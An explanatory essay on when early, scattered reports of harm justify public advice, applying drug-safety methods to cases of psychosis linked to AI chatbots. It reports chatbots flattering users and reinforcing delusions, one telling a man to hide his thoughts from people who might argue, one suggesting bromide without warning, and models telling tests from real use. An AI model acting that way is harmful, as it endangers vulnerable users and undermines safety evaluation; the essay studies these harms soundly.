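# When scattered reports of harm justify public advice on how to use AI

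## The decision to warn before the evidence is complete

In February 2026 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard urged people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, to be careful with AI chatbots. His group had just searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. In *New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of the study, he said knowledge was still limited but argued that there was already enough to call chatbots risky for such patients.

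Serious harms from a new product usually come to light through scattered reports, as when a doctor sees an odd case, a family talks to a newspaper, or a lawyer files a suit. Measuring how often the harm occurs takes longer, often years, and people keep using the product in the meantime. Anyone who holds the early reports has to decide whether to issue a public advisory, which is a nonbinding recommendation that some or all of the public change what they do. Medicine has had the most practice at making this decision. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, governments built systems to monitor medicines for harm after they go on sale. This field, called pharmacovigilance, has developed most of the vocabulary for such decisions.

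### What an expert can do with a few reports

A psychiatrist may have ten accounts of people who became deluded over weeks of talking to a chatbot, and nothing to compare them with. Staying silent has no immediate drawback and can end at any time, but any harm that occurs in the meantime can't be undone. *Public health ethical issues*, a British report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics on the state's role in public health, counts "doing nothing" as an active decision by the state. Staying silent is also an active decision for an expert who is one of the few people to have seen the reports.

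A call for research needs little more than a plausible suspicion. If the suspicion is wrong, some money and researchers' time are wasted. But research protects nobody until the results arrive.

An alert to professionals requires a little more evidence, because it takes up clinicians' attention. But clinicians can adapt a warning to each patient, and patients' answers provide new evidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, recommends among other things that clinicians consider asking which chatbots a patient uses, for what purpose and how often. One case is probably enough to justify that advice.

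Advice to a vulnerable group is the first step at which members of the public are asked to give something up. There should be some reason to think that this group in particular is in danger, and its members must be able to tell that they belong to it. People diagnosed with bipolar disorder can tell that a warning is meant for them, but a warning to "people prone to delusions" mostly fails in this respect because many of them do not know that they are.

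Advice to everyone burdens many people whom the product would never have harmed, so it needs stronger evidence unless it asks very little of them. A handful of fraud reports can justify telling the public to ring a relative back before wiring money to someone who sounds like them, but would not justify telling everyone to give up chatbots. Either kind of advice is easy to retract formally, but the retraction won't reach everyone who heard the warning.

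Besides advice, the options include product changes and legal restrictions. A company can make its chatbot less flattering in one update and undo the change in the next, without users having to do anything. A law takes months or years to pass and about as long to repeal, and it binds even people who would gladly have taken the risk. A modest product change may therefore need less evidence than advice to everyone, even though it seems more drastic.

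Drug regulators have a similar range of options. After they assess a suspected side effect, they may continue routine monitoring, seek further studies, amend the product information or impose urgent restrictions, according to *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*. *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the European Union's policy for acting under scientific uncertainty, lists research funding and public information alongside legal acts. Any measure must be proportionate, and the authorities must examine the costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

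Experts seldom recommend only one response. Østergaard's statement contained at least four: he asked clinicians to discuss chatbots with their patients, urged caution for people with severe mental illness, wanted controlled trials before anyone relies on chatbots for therapy, and called for central regulation. These do not all rest on the same evidence. A suspicion is enough to justify clinicians asking patients about chatbots. His case for regulation relied on the argument that companies alone now decide whether their products are safe enough. A person could accept that argument while doubting the case reports, or the reverse.

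People can ignore advice, unlike regulation, which binds everyone it covers. The burden of advice also falls on those who follow it, and only indirectly on the company whose product prompted it. This is a problem because the people most likely to heed a warning are probably the careful ones, while someone whom a chatbot has already convinced of a secret mission has little reason to listen. The burden of following such advice is not trivial. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used such chatbots for mental health. The samples came from the general population in Germany and the UK, and from existing chatbot users in the United States.

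*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. Public advice reduces the risk of acting too early because a recommendation does not have to be repealed, but it protects people from harm only to the extent that they follow it.

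### Signals, coincidences and alarms

An anecdotal report describes one or a few cases of suspected harm, with no comparison group. Under the standard drug-safety definition, a signal is information from one or more sources that suggests "a new potentially causal association" between an intervention and an event, or a new aspect of a known association, and that is "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action" (Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences [CIOMS], 2025, glossary).

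Verificatory action means checking. CIOMS adapted its wording from two drug-safety researchers, Hauben and Aronson, whose version went beyond checking. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives their last phrase as "verificatory and, when necessary, remedial actions". The CIOMS wording makes a signal a reason to investigate but leaves open whether it is also a reason to advise anyone.

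European drug regulators also keep the two steps separate. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), they detect a signal, then validate, confirm, prioritise and assess it before recommending action. A "confirmed" signal is one that deserves further discussion at EU level. It does not mean that the drug caused the harm. If assessors cannot establish a causal link at that point, they call the signal "refuted", which is weaker than showing that the drug was not the cause. The guideline also leaves room for early warnings. A company that sees, for example, an unexpected rise in deaths during a study can raise an "emerging safety issue", which may call for prompt communication to patients.

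The main reason not to treat every report as a discovery is that some cases are coincidental, meaning that the person was exposed to the suspected cause but would have come to harm anyway. The number of coincidental cases depends on the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs in a population whether or not the suspected cause is present. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) estimates how many such cases to expect during a vaccination campaign. One of its examples is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. At the rate used in the paper, fewer than one person in 100,000 develops it each year. Yet if 10 million people receive a vaccine, 7.71 coincidental cases would be expected within the next six weeks, and each would look to the patient's family very much like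 an injury from the vaccine.

A run of coincidental cases can lead an expert to raise a false alarm, a warning about a harm that the exposure turns out not to cause. The opposite mistake is a missed alarm, in which the harm was real and early reports of it existed, but nobody gave a timely warning.

| | The exposure causes the harm | The exposure does not cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts warn | Timely warning: those who follow the advice avoid some of the harm | False alarm: those who follow the advice lose a benefit for nothing, and may trust the next warning less |
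| Experts do not warn | Missed alarm: harm continues that a warning could have reduced | Justified silence: nobody gives anything up |

Experts must decide whether to warn the public before they know whether the harm is real. The two possible errors, a false alarm and a missed alarm, partly resemble false positives and false negatives in statistics. But CIOMS notes that a false negative usually comes from studying too few people, whereas a missed alarm can happen without any study, when someone has the reports and does not issue a warning.

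The table also oversimplifies. A chatbot might seriously harm a few people with a particular illness and no one else. Advice to that group would then belong in the top left cell, but the same advice to the whole public would be needless for nearly everyone who followed it.

### What makes exposure to a chatbot unusual

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, picked keywords out of what users typed and turned them into questions. If a user mentioned their mother, it replied with a request to hear more about her. Users found even that comforting. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and so can reply fluently on almost any subject. Developers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. People tend to like agreement,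 which is one likely cause of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

Sycophancy is one way a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. If a man half believes that his neighbours are spying on him, a friend will probably argue, but a chatbot may give him reasons to believe it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, describes an "amplification spiral" proposed by Augustin and colleagues, in which the chatbot matches the user's language, tailors its replies to the person and agrees, until it is helping to build the delusion. The review treats this as a hypothesis. It also treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis. The term refers to psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use, without assuming what causes them.

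Exposure to such a product differs from exposure to a drug in several ways, starting with scale. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in early 2026, and by September OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of its own in its "DevDay 2026 Recap". If a product with that many users harms one in a million each year, it harms 1,200 people a year, so missing a real problem does more damage than it would with a smaller user base. False alarms are also more likely, because psychosis and suicide were common enough before chatbots existed that many users will be affected by coincidence.

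Chatbots also keep changing, so reports about them don't accumulate as they do for a drug that contains the same molecule for decades. A developer can alter a chatbot's behaviour overnight without changing its name, and the model in a case report may be gone before the report is published. Sceptics can fairly object that old cases may not apply to the current version, but that is little comfort to the public, because any harms from the new version have had even less time to appear.

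AI models also go through no trial on people before release comparable to a drug trial. Drug trials are fairly small and short, and they select their participants, so rare harms often surface only after approval. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 will probably include no case. But drug trials do compare people who took the drug with people who did not, and the company has to present the results before it may sell the drug. For most other products in the EU, consumers must generally demonstrate the danger; the exceptions, according to EUR-Lex, are medicines, pesticides and food additives. AI companies do test their models before release, but these tests are not trials of the effects on users, and Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become harder to do reliably because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

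Harm from a chatbot may develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A safety test that checks each reply separately could miss this kind of harm.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about early warnings often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions. One is whether chatbot use ever brings on or worsens psychosis in someone who would otherwise have escaped it. Another is how common that harm is, which requires knowing both the number of cases and how many people use chatbots. The third is a decision about whether to advise anyone to act differently now, and it depends partly on the burden the advice would impose.

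News coverage shows how easily the first two merge. In an April 2026 article in Stuff, a South African site, a psychiatrist at the Université de Montréal described a study of 71 news stories about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. Suicide accounted for more than half of the cases whose severity was clear. As the article points out, that proportion reflects which cases newspapers report, and there was no reliable estimate of the true frequency. The stories also gave little evidence of cause. Many blamed the chatbot, but they referred to formal clinical or police records in only one case.

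Better counting helps show how often a harm occurs, but it doesn't answer the other questions. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reviewed the records of 215,712 patients and found the condition rare overall, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A rare harm can still be real and worth warning people about. Reports can also overstate the evidence for harm. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, presents the Danish study as evidence of "realized harm", although the researchers had said they could not document a direct causal link.

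The third question, whether to advise caution, can be answered before the other two. Doctors keep prescribing many drugs with proven, carefully measured side effects because the benefits outweigh them. Conversely, a grave harm that is merely plausible can justify a precaution with little downside. Østergaard considered the cause unproven and the frequency unknown, though probably higher than most people think, but still advised caution now for people with severe mental illness. It is less clear that this precaution has little downside, because his study also found patients who seemed to benefit from chatbots, using them to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

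## What a single report can establish

A report on one patient has no comparison group, so anyone judging it has to compare the patient's condition before, during and after the exposure. Doctors have judged suspected side effects this way for decades. Single cases range from nearly conclusive to very ambiguous.

### What makes one case convincing

The harm must begin after the exposure, and soon enough for the exposure to be a plausible cause. A widely used scale from the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala starts from this requirement. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* explains that assessors rate a link "unlikely" if the timing makes it improbable, "possible" if the timing fits but something else could also explain the harm, and "probable" if the timing fits and nothing else explains it. If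 someone develops psychosis in the third week of heavy chatbot use, the timing fits, but it would fit just as well with a stressful job they started the same week, so timing alone can support a rating no higher than "possible".

Withdrawal and re-exposure provide much stronger evidence. If the harm stops when the exposure stops and returns when the exposure resumes, the patient serves as their own comparison, and coincidence would have to explain both changes. This evidence is usually missing. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, a study at an Ethiopian hospital, covers 52 patients with suspected reactions. In 28 cases nobody knew whether stopping the drug had helped, and in 41 nobody knew whether the reaction would return if the patient took it again. Doctors are reluctant to repeat a treatment that seems to have hurt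 someone, and sending a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether the delusions return would be just as hard to defend.

The absence of the pattern is also evidence. The first recorded patient with aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, was a young pregnant woman in 1888, and pregnancy was listed as a possible cause for more than a century. Vandenbroucke (2001) writes in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* that he and his colleagues came to doubt the link because, in several later cases, the disease neither improved when the pregnancy ended nor came back with the next one. There were also surprisingly few cases, given how many women had been pregnant since 1888.

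A single report is more convincing when there is a known mechanism or a dose-response relationship, in which heavier exposure brings more harm. It is also more convincing when the harm almost never happens otherwise, because coincidence is then unlikely. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, contrast the limb defects that thalidomide caused, which should have been easy to recognise, with hepatitis, which has so many other causes that a drug's contribution is hard to see. They also note that a side effect can look just like the disease being treated, as when a drug for irregular heartbeat makes the heartbeat irregular. Chatbots raise a similar difficulty, since some people turn to them because they are already distressed or can't sleep.

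The remaining task is to exclude other causes. The Naranjo scale, a ten-question scorecard for suspected drug reactions, covers this and most of the other criteria. *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients* applies it to cases of an inflammatory disease after cancer immunotherapy. One case scored seven points: two because the illness followed the drug, two because no alternative cause remained, and one each for improvement after stopping, earlier conclusive reports and objective confirmation. It scored nothing for re-exposure because the patient never received the drug again. Much of the total depends on someone's judgment about whether the doctors looked hard enough for other causes, so it is less precise than it looks.

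### How 47 anecdotes turned out

Few people have checked how often such reports prove right. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) found 52 first reports of suspected reactions in four leading medical journals from 1963. Five came from deliberate studies of effects that researchers had reason to expect. The other 47 were anecdotal, and many described a single patient. Venning judged each report on the evidence it contained and, where reasonable doubt remained, searched textbooks, databases and the British regulator's files for confirmation published or recorded in the following 18 years.

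| Type of anecdotal report | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reactions, local reactions, and known reactions to a drug in a new form or brand | 14 | Venning accepted all 14 |
| Other reactions with convincing evidence in the report: re-exposure (5), known pharmacology or similar evidence (8), a rare event that recurred (1) | 14 | Venning accepted all 14 |
| Reports without convincing evidence | 19 | Later evidence verified 7 and left 12 unverified |

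In all, 35 of the 47 anecdotes (74%) count as correct. But of the 19 that lacked convincing evidence at the time, 12 (63%) remained unverified. Venning presented both readings: "more than 70% true positives" or, at worst, about two-thirds false alarms. Both percentages are correct, but they cover different anecdotes. The higher one estimates the chance that any published anecdote was correct, including convincing ones such as a report of a patient who collapsed minutes after receiving a drug. The lower one applies only to anecdotes that were doubtful to begin with.

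For someone with a report of psychosis after weeks of chatbot use, the 19 doubtful reports are the better guide, because psychosis has many other causes and, unlike an allergic reaction, does not appear within minutes. Later writers have tended to quote the more favorable figure. Vandenbroucke called the record "amazingly good", and Stricker and Psaty thought it satisfactory.

Later evidence confirmed only seven of the 35 reports counted as successes. Venning accepted the other 28 because they met criteria that seemed sensible, so the data cannot show that the criteria work. Venning recognised this and called for a larger series to test whether the criteria predict later verification.

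An unverified report is not necessarily false. Eight of the 12 unverified reports concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, with no further published case in 18 years. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been real reactions too rare to turn up again. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. So many people have these problems anyway that further anecdotes could not show whether the drug was the cause. Verification can also be slow. One of the seven confirmed reports linked the pill to heart attacks. It took seven years for a study to support the link and 13 for experts to generally accept it, so an audit in 1968 would have counted the report as unverified.

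Venning proposed that regulators treat an anecdote as convincing if it has one of these features:

- the reaction returned on re-exposure;
- the drug's known pharmacology could explain it;
- it was acute and immediate;
- it occurred at the site where the patient received the drug;
- the drug already caused the same reaction by another route;
- a very rare event occurred repeatedly.

Venning added that a cluster of cases at high doses would also be persuasive.

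More recent follow-ups suggest that most suspicions go unexamined. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes an earlier project that followed 63 suspected reactions from case reports published in 1997. Almost six years later, 52 of them (83%) had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. Manufacturers had nevertheless added 15 of the 63 to their product information, although only one of those 15 had been confirmed. In the 2024 paper, Loke and colleagues found no study confirming any of 56 newer signals, which researchers had identified by statistically screening side-effect databases.

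Hardly anyone had tried to test the other suspicions, so 3 out of 63 is not a success rate of 5%. The finding is more useful as a guide to what happens after an expert publishes a worrying case. On this record, a follow-up study usually doesn't come, so waiting for one is less prudent than it sounds.

Regulators used case reports as evidence for 71% of the medicinal products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. The share has fallen to 35% since 2000, though that figure covers fairly few products. Case reports have thus often had more influence in practice than their low rank in textbooks suggests, even on withdrawal, which is a far more drastic step than advising caution.

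### Anecdotes that need no confirmation

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further than Venning. They are the two researchers whose definition of a signal CIOMS later adapted, and they argue that some well-documented anecdotes establish the cause without any further study. They describe four types:

- The drug itself, or something the body turns it into, makes up the damage. A kidney stone composed mostly of the diuretic triamterene is an example.
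- The place or pattern of the injury identifies the drug, as with mouth ulcers where a patient applied aspirin.
- A physical or chemical test demonstrates the effect. For a suspected light allergy, doctors can put the drug on the patient's skin, shine ultraviolet light on it and compare the result with untreated and unlit patches.
- The patient has an infection, and tests match the microbe to one in the product.

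None of these depends on timing. Aronson and Hauben compare them to ways of proving a crime, such as catching the suspect red-handed or finding the suspect's DNA all over the scene. They also warn that a drug can be present without having caused the harm. A kidney stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug along the way. Even a definitive case shows only that the harm can happen, and estimating the risk takes a study of many people.

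A delusion leaves no physical deposit that a laboratory could trace to a conversation. A report of psychosis after weeks of chatting with an AI therefore cannot meet these standards in any obvious way, so it has to be judged by the more ordinary criteria.

### Three patients who used chatbots

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis or mania. She recovered in hospital, went home and resumed using the chatbot. Three months later the delusions returned. From this summary alone, the case seems to meet the strongest criterion on Venning's list.

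The full history is much less clear. Before the first episode she had lost a lot of sleep while on call, and she was taking a prescribed stimulant. In hospital her doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic medication. After she left, her own psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and then she lost more sleep because of air travel. A useful re-exposure test changes one thing and holds the rest steady, but here four things changed at about the same time. Any one of them, or some combination, might explain the relapse. Pierre and colleagues also report that the second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which by then ran on a newer model that she found harder to manipulate. They accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live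 Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

The case rates as "possible" on the Uppsala scale. It still justifies asking patients about chatbot use, and it gives some support for warning people against long sessions when they have not slept. It cannot show that the same woman would have been in danger if she had been rested and off stimulants.

A Danish case from August 2026 is stronger on this point. A man in his twenties developed a severe manic episode in which he believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and had used no drugs. His smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. He was under strain from a thesis he had to finish, serious illness in the family and an injured foot,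 but many students experience similar strain without becoming psychotic.

The timing also fits. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. His delusions developed over about the next four weeks, and his family noticed a change around the end of that period. The case gives little evidence about whether stopping ChatGPT would help, however, because he kept using it in hospital. It still confirmed his ideas there, yet staff saw his symptoms ease. He later said that he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, but seven months later he was well and working full-time.

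The patient is sure that none of it would have happened without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists agree, but concede that they cannot know what would have happened otherwise. Their concession deserves more weight than their agreement, because a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no family history. The absence of every familiar risk factor makes the chatbot a more likely cause, but some people with none of those factors fell ill before chatbots existed. Finding out whether there are more such cases than expected by chance requires population figures.

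*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the third patient, a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had decided to eliminate chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the reference range. His psychosis improved over three weeks in hospital, where he received fluids and an antipsychotic. He went home without the antipsychotic and was still stable two weeks later.

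This case has two causal links, one more certain than the other. It is about as certain as a single case allows that bromide made him ill, because the poison was in his blood, doctors have known its effects for a century, and he improved after he stopped taking it. This comes close to the physical proof that Aronson and Hauben have in mind. It is less certain how far ChatGPT led him to take bromide, because his doctors never saw the conversation. The chatbot may have suggested bromide for cleaning, and he may have thought of eating it himself.

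The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test repeats the exposure without endangering the patient, and drug researchers have no exact equivalent. It shows that the product could give a dangerous answer, though not that it gave this man the same one. That is probably enough to justify advising people to ask a pharmacist before swallowing a chemical that a chatbot suggested, since the advice is easy to follow. The test is not evidence that conversation itself can make someone psychotic.

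### What a chat log adds

A doctor who reports a drug reaction almost never observes the mechanism. The doctor sees that the patient took the drug and then fell ill, and has to infer the rest from pharmacology. A chat log records much of the suspected mechanism word for word and in order. It can show who first raised an idea, how often the user came back and how late at night.

A log is also less affected by hindsight than memory is. The Danish patient mentioned in the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but staff did not follow this up. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about similar cases abroad and contacted the journalist, convinced that ChatGPT had played a substantial part in his illness. Reading such an article can change a person's memories, but not the messages they have already sent. When his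 psychiatrist read the full log, it showed how grandiose his beliefs had been, which settled an uncertain diagnosis.

Whole logs are much more useful than excerpts. Selective quotation from the log in the UCSF case, for example, could make a persuasive case for or against the chatbot. The case became famous for the chatbot's reassurance, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." But in the same log, ChatGPT warned the user that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She also pressed for a different answer and urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy".

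Sceptics object that a log in which a chatbot agrees with a delusion does not show that the agreement affected the user. In López González's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist, describes three possibilities. Chatbot use might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might bring the illness on sooner, or make it worse, in someone already prone to it. Or heavy use might only be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania.

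The objection is largely right about agreement, because sycophantic chatbots agree with almost everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot agrees with the user in 95% of the cases where it makes a delusion worse and in 85% of those where it makes no difference. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the chatbot had done harm should raise that to only about 53% after finding agreement in the log. If the log instead had a feature found in 40% of the harmful cases but only 10% of the harmless ones, they should raise it to 80%.

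The useful passages are those that would be surprising if the chatbot had not contributed to the harm. One example is an idea that first appears in a reply and later in what the patient believes or does. Another is conviction that grows after the chatbot agrees and weakens when it objects. In the UCSF log, the woman introduced the belief about her brother, but the chatbot listed his online traces and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". In the Danish log, the chatbot urged the man to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him. This is stronger evidence against the chatbot than praise would be, because it discouraged him from talking to the people most likely to argue with him.

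Even these passages are better evidence about the content of a delusion than about the underlying illness. Delusions have always drawn on the technology of their time, and a person on the edge of mania might have found a grand mission in the television news. Pierre and colleagues reply that a television is a passive object, whereas the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming their patient's delusions. That seems fair for her first episode, if it means that ChatGPT helped build and strengthen the belief. But she might still have fallen ill without it, and her second episode suggests that she could fall ill with little encouragement.

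The log is therefore better evidence that the chatbot aggravated the psychosis than that it triggered it. Advice to people who already have a psychotic illness needs only evidence that a chatbot can worsen symptoms. To warn that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, we need evidence of a trigger. The Danish case is better evidence of that than the UCSF case, though it involves only one man.

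## When reports exceed coincidence

The Danish student's psychiatrists could not know what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. With several reports, researchers can also look for an effect by comparing the number received with the number that coincidence alone would produce. This comparison works well for rare harms but badly for common ones.

### Expected and observed reports

Three figures give the expected number:

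expected coincidental reports = people exposed × background rate × share of cases reported

Suppose 500,000 people take a new drug for a year, and a certain blood disorder affects one person in 100,000 each year even without the drug. About five of them will develop it by coincidence. If doctors report one case in ten, the regulator should expect about 0.5 reports by coincidence.

The regulator then needs to know how often chance would deliver two or three reports when the average is 0.5. Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1991), in *Spontaneous reporting*, proposed a test for this purpose. It uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If λ reports are expected, the probability of receiving exactly k is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!. Adding up the probabilities for 0.5 expected reports gives these results:

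| Reports received | Chance of at least this many by coincidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

Under the conventional 5% cut-off, it would take at least three reports to trigger an alert. *False-positives in spontaneous reporting* (Bégaud and colleagues, 1994) found that coincidence can plausibly explain only one to three reports in most situations a regulator meets. For very rare conditions, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels away, the paper treats more than three reports as a strong warning that requires investigation.

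The weakest of the three inputs is usually the share of cases reported. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* found harmful events at 37 times the rate of voluntary reporting by systematically searching records, which implies that staff reported about 3% of them. Assuming a low share makes a handful of reports look alarming, because it lowers the number expected by coincidence. If doctors in the example reported every case, the regulator would expect five reports by coincidence and would need ten to trigger an alert. An analyst who fears a false alarm can therefore assume full reporting. If the observed number is still too high, an underestimate of the share reported cannot explain the excess.

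Passing the test does not show that a drug is safe. Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues modelled the chance of detecting a real reaction in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting* (1992). That chance depends on the same three inputs and on how much the drug raises the risk. If the drug in the example doubled the risk, the regulator would expect one report instead of 0.5, and would receive three or more only 8% of the time. If the drug multiplied the risk by ten, the regulator would receive three or more 88% of the time. Scattered reports can therefore reveal a large effect on a rare condition, but usually not a modest one.

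### Why 319,000 cases would not be evidence

Psychosis is too common for this test to work on a product with as many users as ChatGPT. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled estimates from 27 publications and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 319,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. If only one in 1,000 of these people were publicly reported as a chatbot case, there would still be about 319 coincidental reports a year.

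The background rate is also too uncertain to reveal an excess. The confidence interval around the pooled rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7, which puts the expected total between 264,000 and 380,000. If chatbots caused 20,000 extra cases a year, the total would still fit within that range. If the rate were known exactly, even a small excess would be visible, because random variation would move a total of 319,000 by only about 1,000 in either direction.

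Even this range is too narrow, because it describes uncertainty about an average and ChatGPT's users are not an average population. The estimates that Jongsma and colleagues collected differ by country, age and method of counting:

| Source of the rate | New cases per 100,000 people a year | Expected among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 60–64, multinational study | 5.5 | 66,000 |
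| Santiago, Spain | 6.3 | 76,000 |
| Pooled estimate | 26.6 | 319,000 |
| People aged 18–24, multinational study | 44.2 | 530,000 |
| United States | 90.0 | 1,080,000 |

A young user base raises the expected number. The effect of geography is harder to guess, because 79% of the studies in the review came from Europe and only 6% from Asia. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* gives rates for all psychotic disorders ranging from 15.8 per 100,000 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India. Some of the variation arises because studies based on whole-population registers find more cases than studies of people who turn up at a clinic.

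Users' mental health could matter more than either age or country. In *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?*, people with a bipolar risk syndrome (early signs that they might develop bipolar disorder) developed psychosis at a rate of 24.1 per 1,000 a year. That rate comes from small studies, but it is about 90 times the pooled rate for the general population. If 1% of ChatGPT's users were in this group, they alone would account for about 289,000 coincidental cases a year. All of these figures count only new illness, so coincidental worsening of existing psychosis would add more cases.

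The raw count of reports should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether chatbots cause harm. A sceptic can reasonably attribute 50 or 500 cases to coincidence, but that doesn't show chatbots are harmless, because 500 cases caused by chatbots would be hard to notice among the coincidental ones.

Counting reports is still useful for harms that almost never happen without AI. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that a few more cases among people who had replaced their table salt on a chatbot's advice would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

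### What coincidence would not produce

For psychosis, a better approach is to count only cases with some feature that coincidence would rarely produce. Timing may be one such feature. If someone develops an unrelated psychosis during two years of chatbot use, the chance that it began in any particular four-week period is about 4%. So if most patients in a complete series fell ill within four weeks of starting to use a chatbot heavily, the pattern would be difficult to attribute to chance. The heavy use might still be an early symptom, but chat logs and sleep records can help show whether it began before the illness.

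Comparing model versions avoids some of this difficulty, because there is no reason to expect mental illness to follow a company's release schedule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of hospitals normally sees ten chatbot-related cases every four weeks, but sees 25 in the four weeks when a particularly sycophantic version is in service. A jump that large would happen by chance in only about one in 20,000 such periods. The hospitals would not need to know the worldwide background rate or the number of users, as long as neither changed much during the comparison. They would need to record the date and model version for each case, and to look for cases equally hard throughout. A drop in cases after the company retired the version would strengthen the evidence, much as a single patient's improvement after stopping use does.

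The content of delusions is harder to use as evidence. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, so many delusions that chatbots did not cause will now be about them, and an AI theme alone is weak evidence of a link. The case would be stronger if patients who had never met or read about one another adopted the same odd idea, and researchers found that a particular model tended to introduce it unprompted. That would be closer to matching a patient's infection to a microbe in the product.

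### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing reports with other reports. It asks whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. In this invented example, the reaction is hepatitis:

| | Hepatitis | All other reactions | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
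| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Hepatitis accounts for 2% of the reports about drug X and 0.5% of those about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. Analysts commonly raise an alert if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. For drug X it is above 40, so the drug meets all three criteria.

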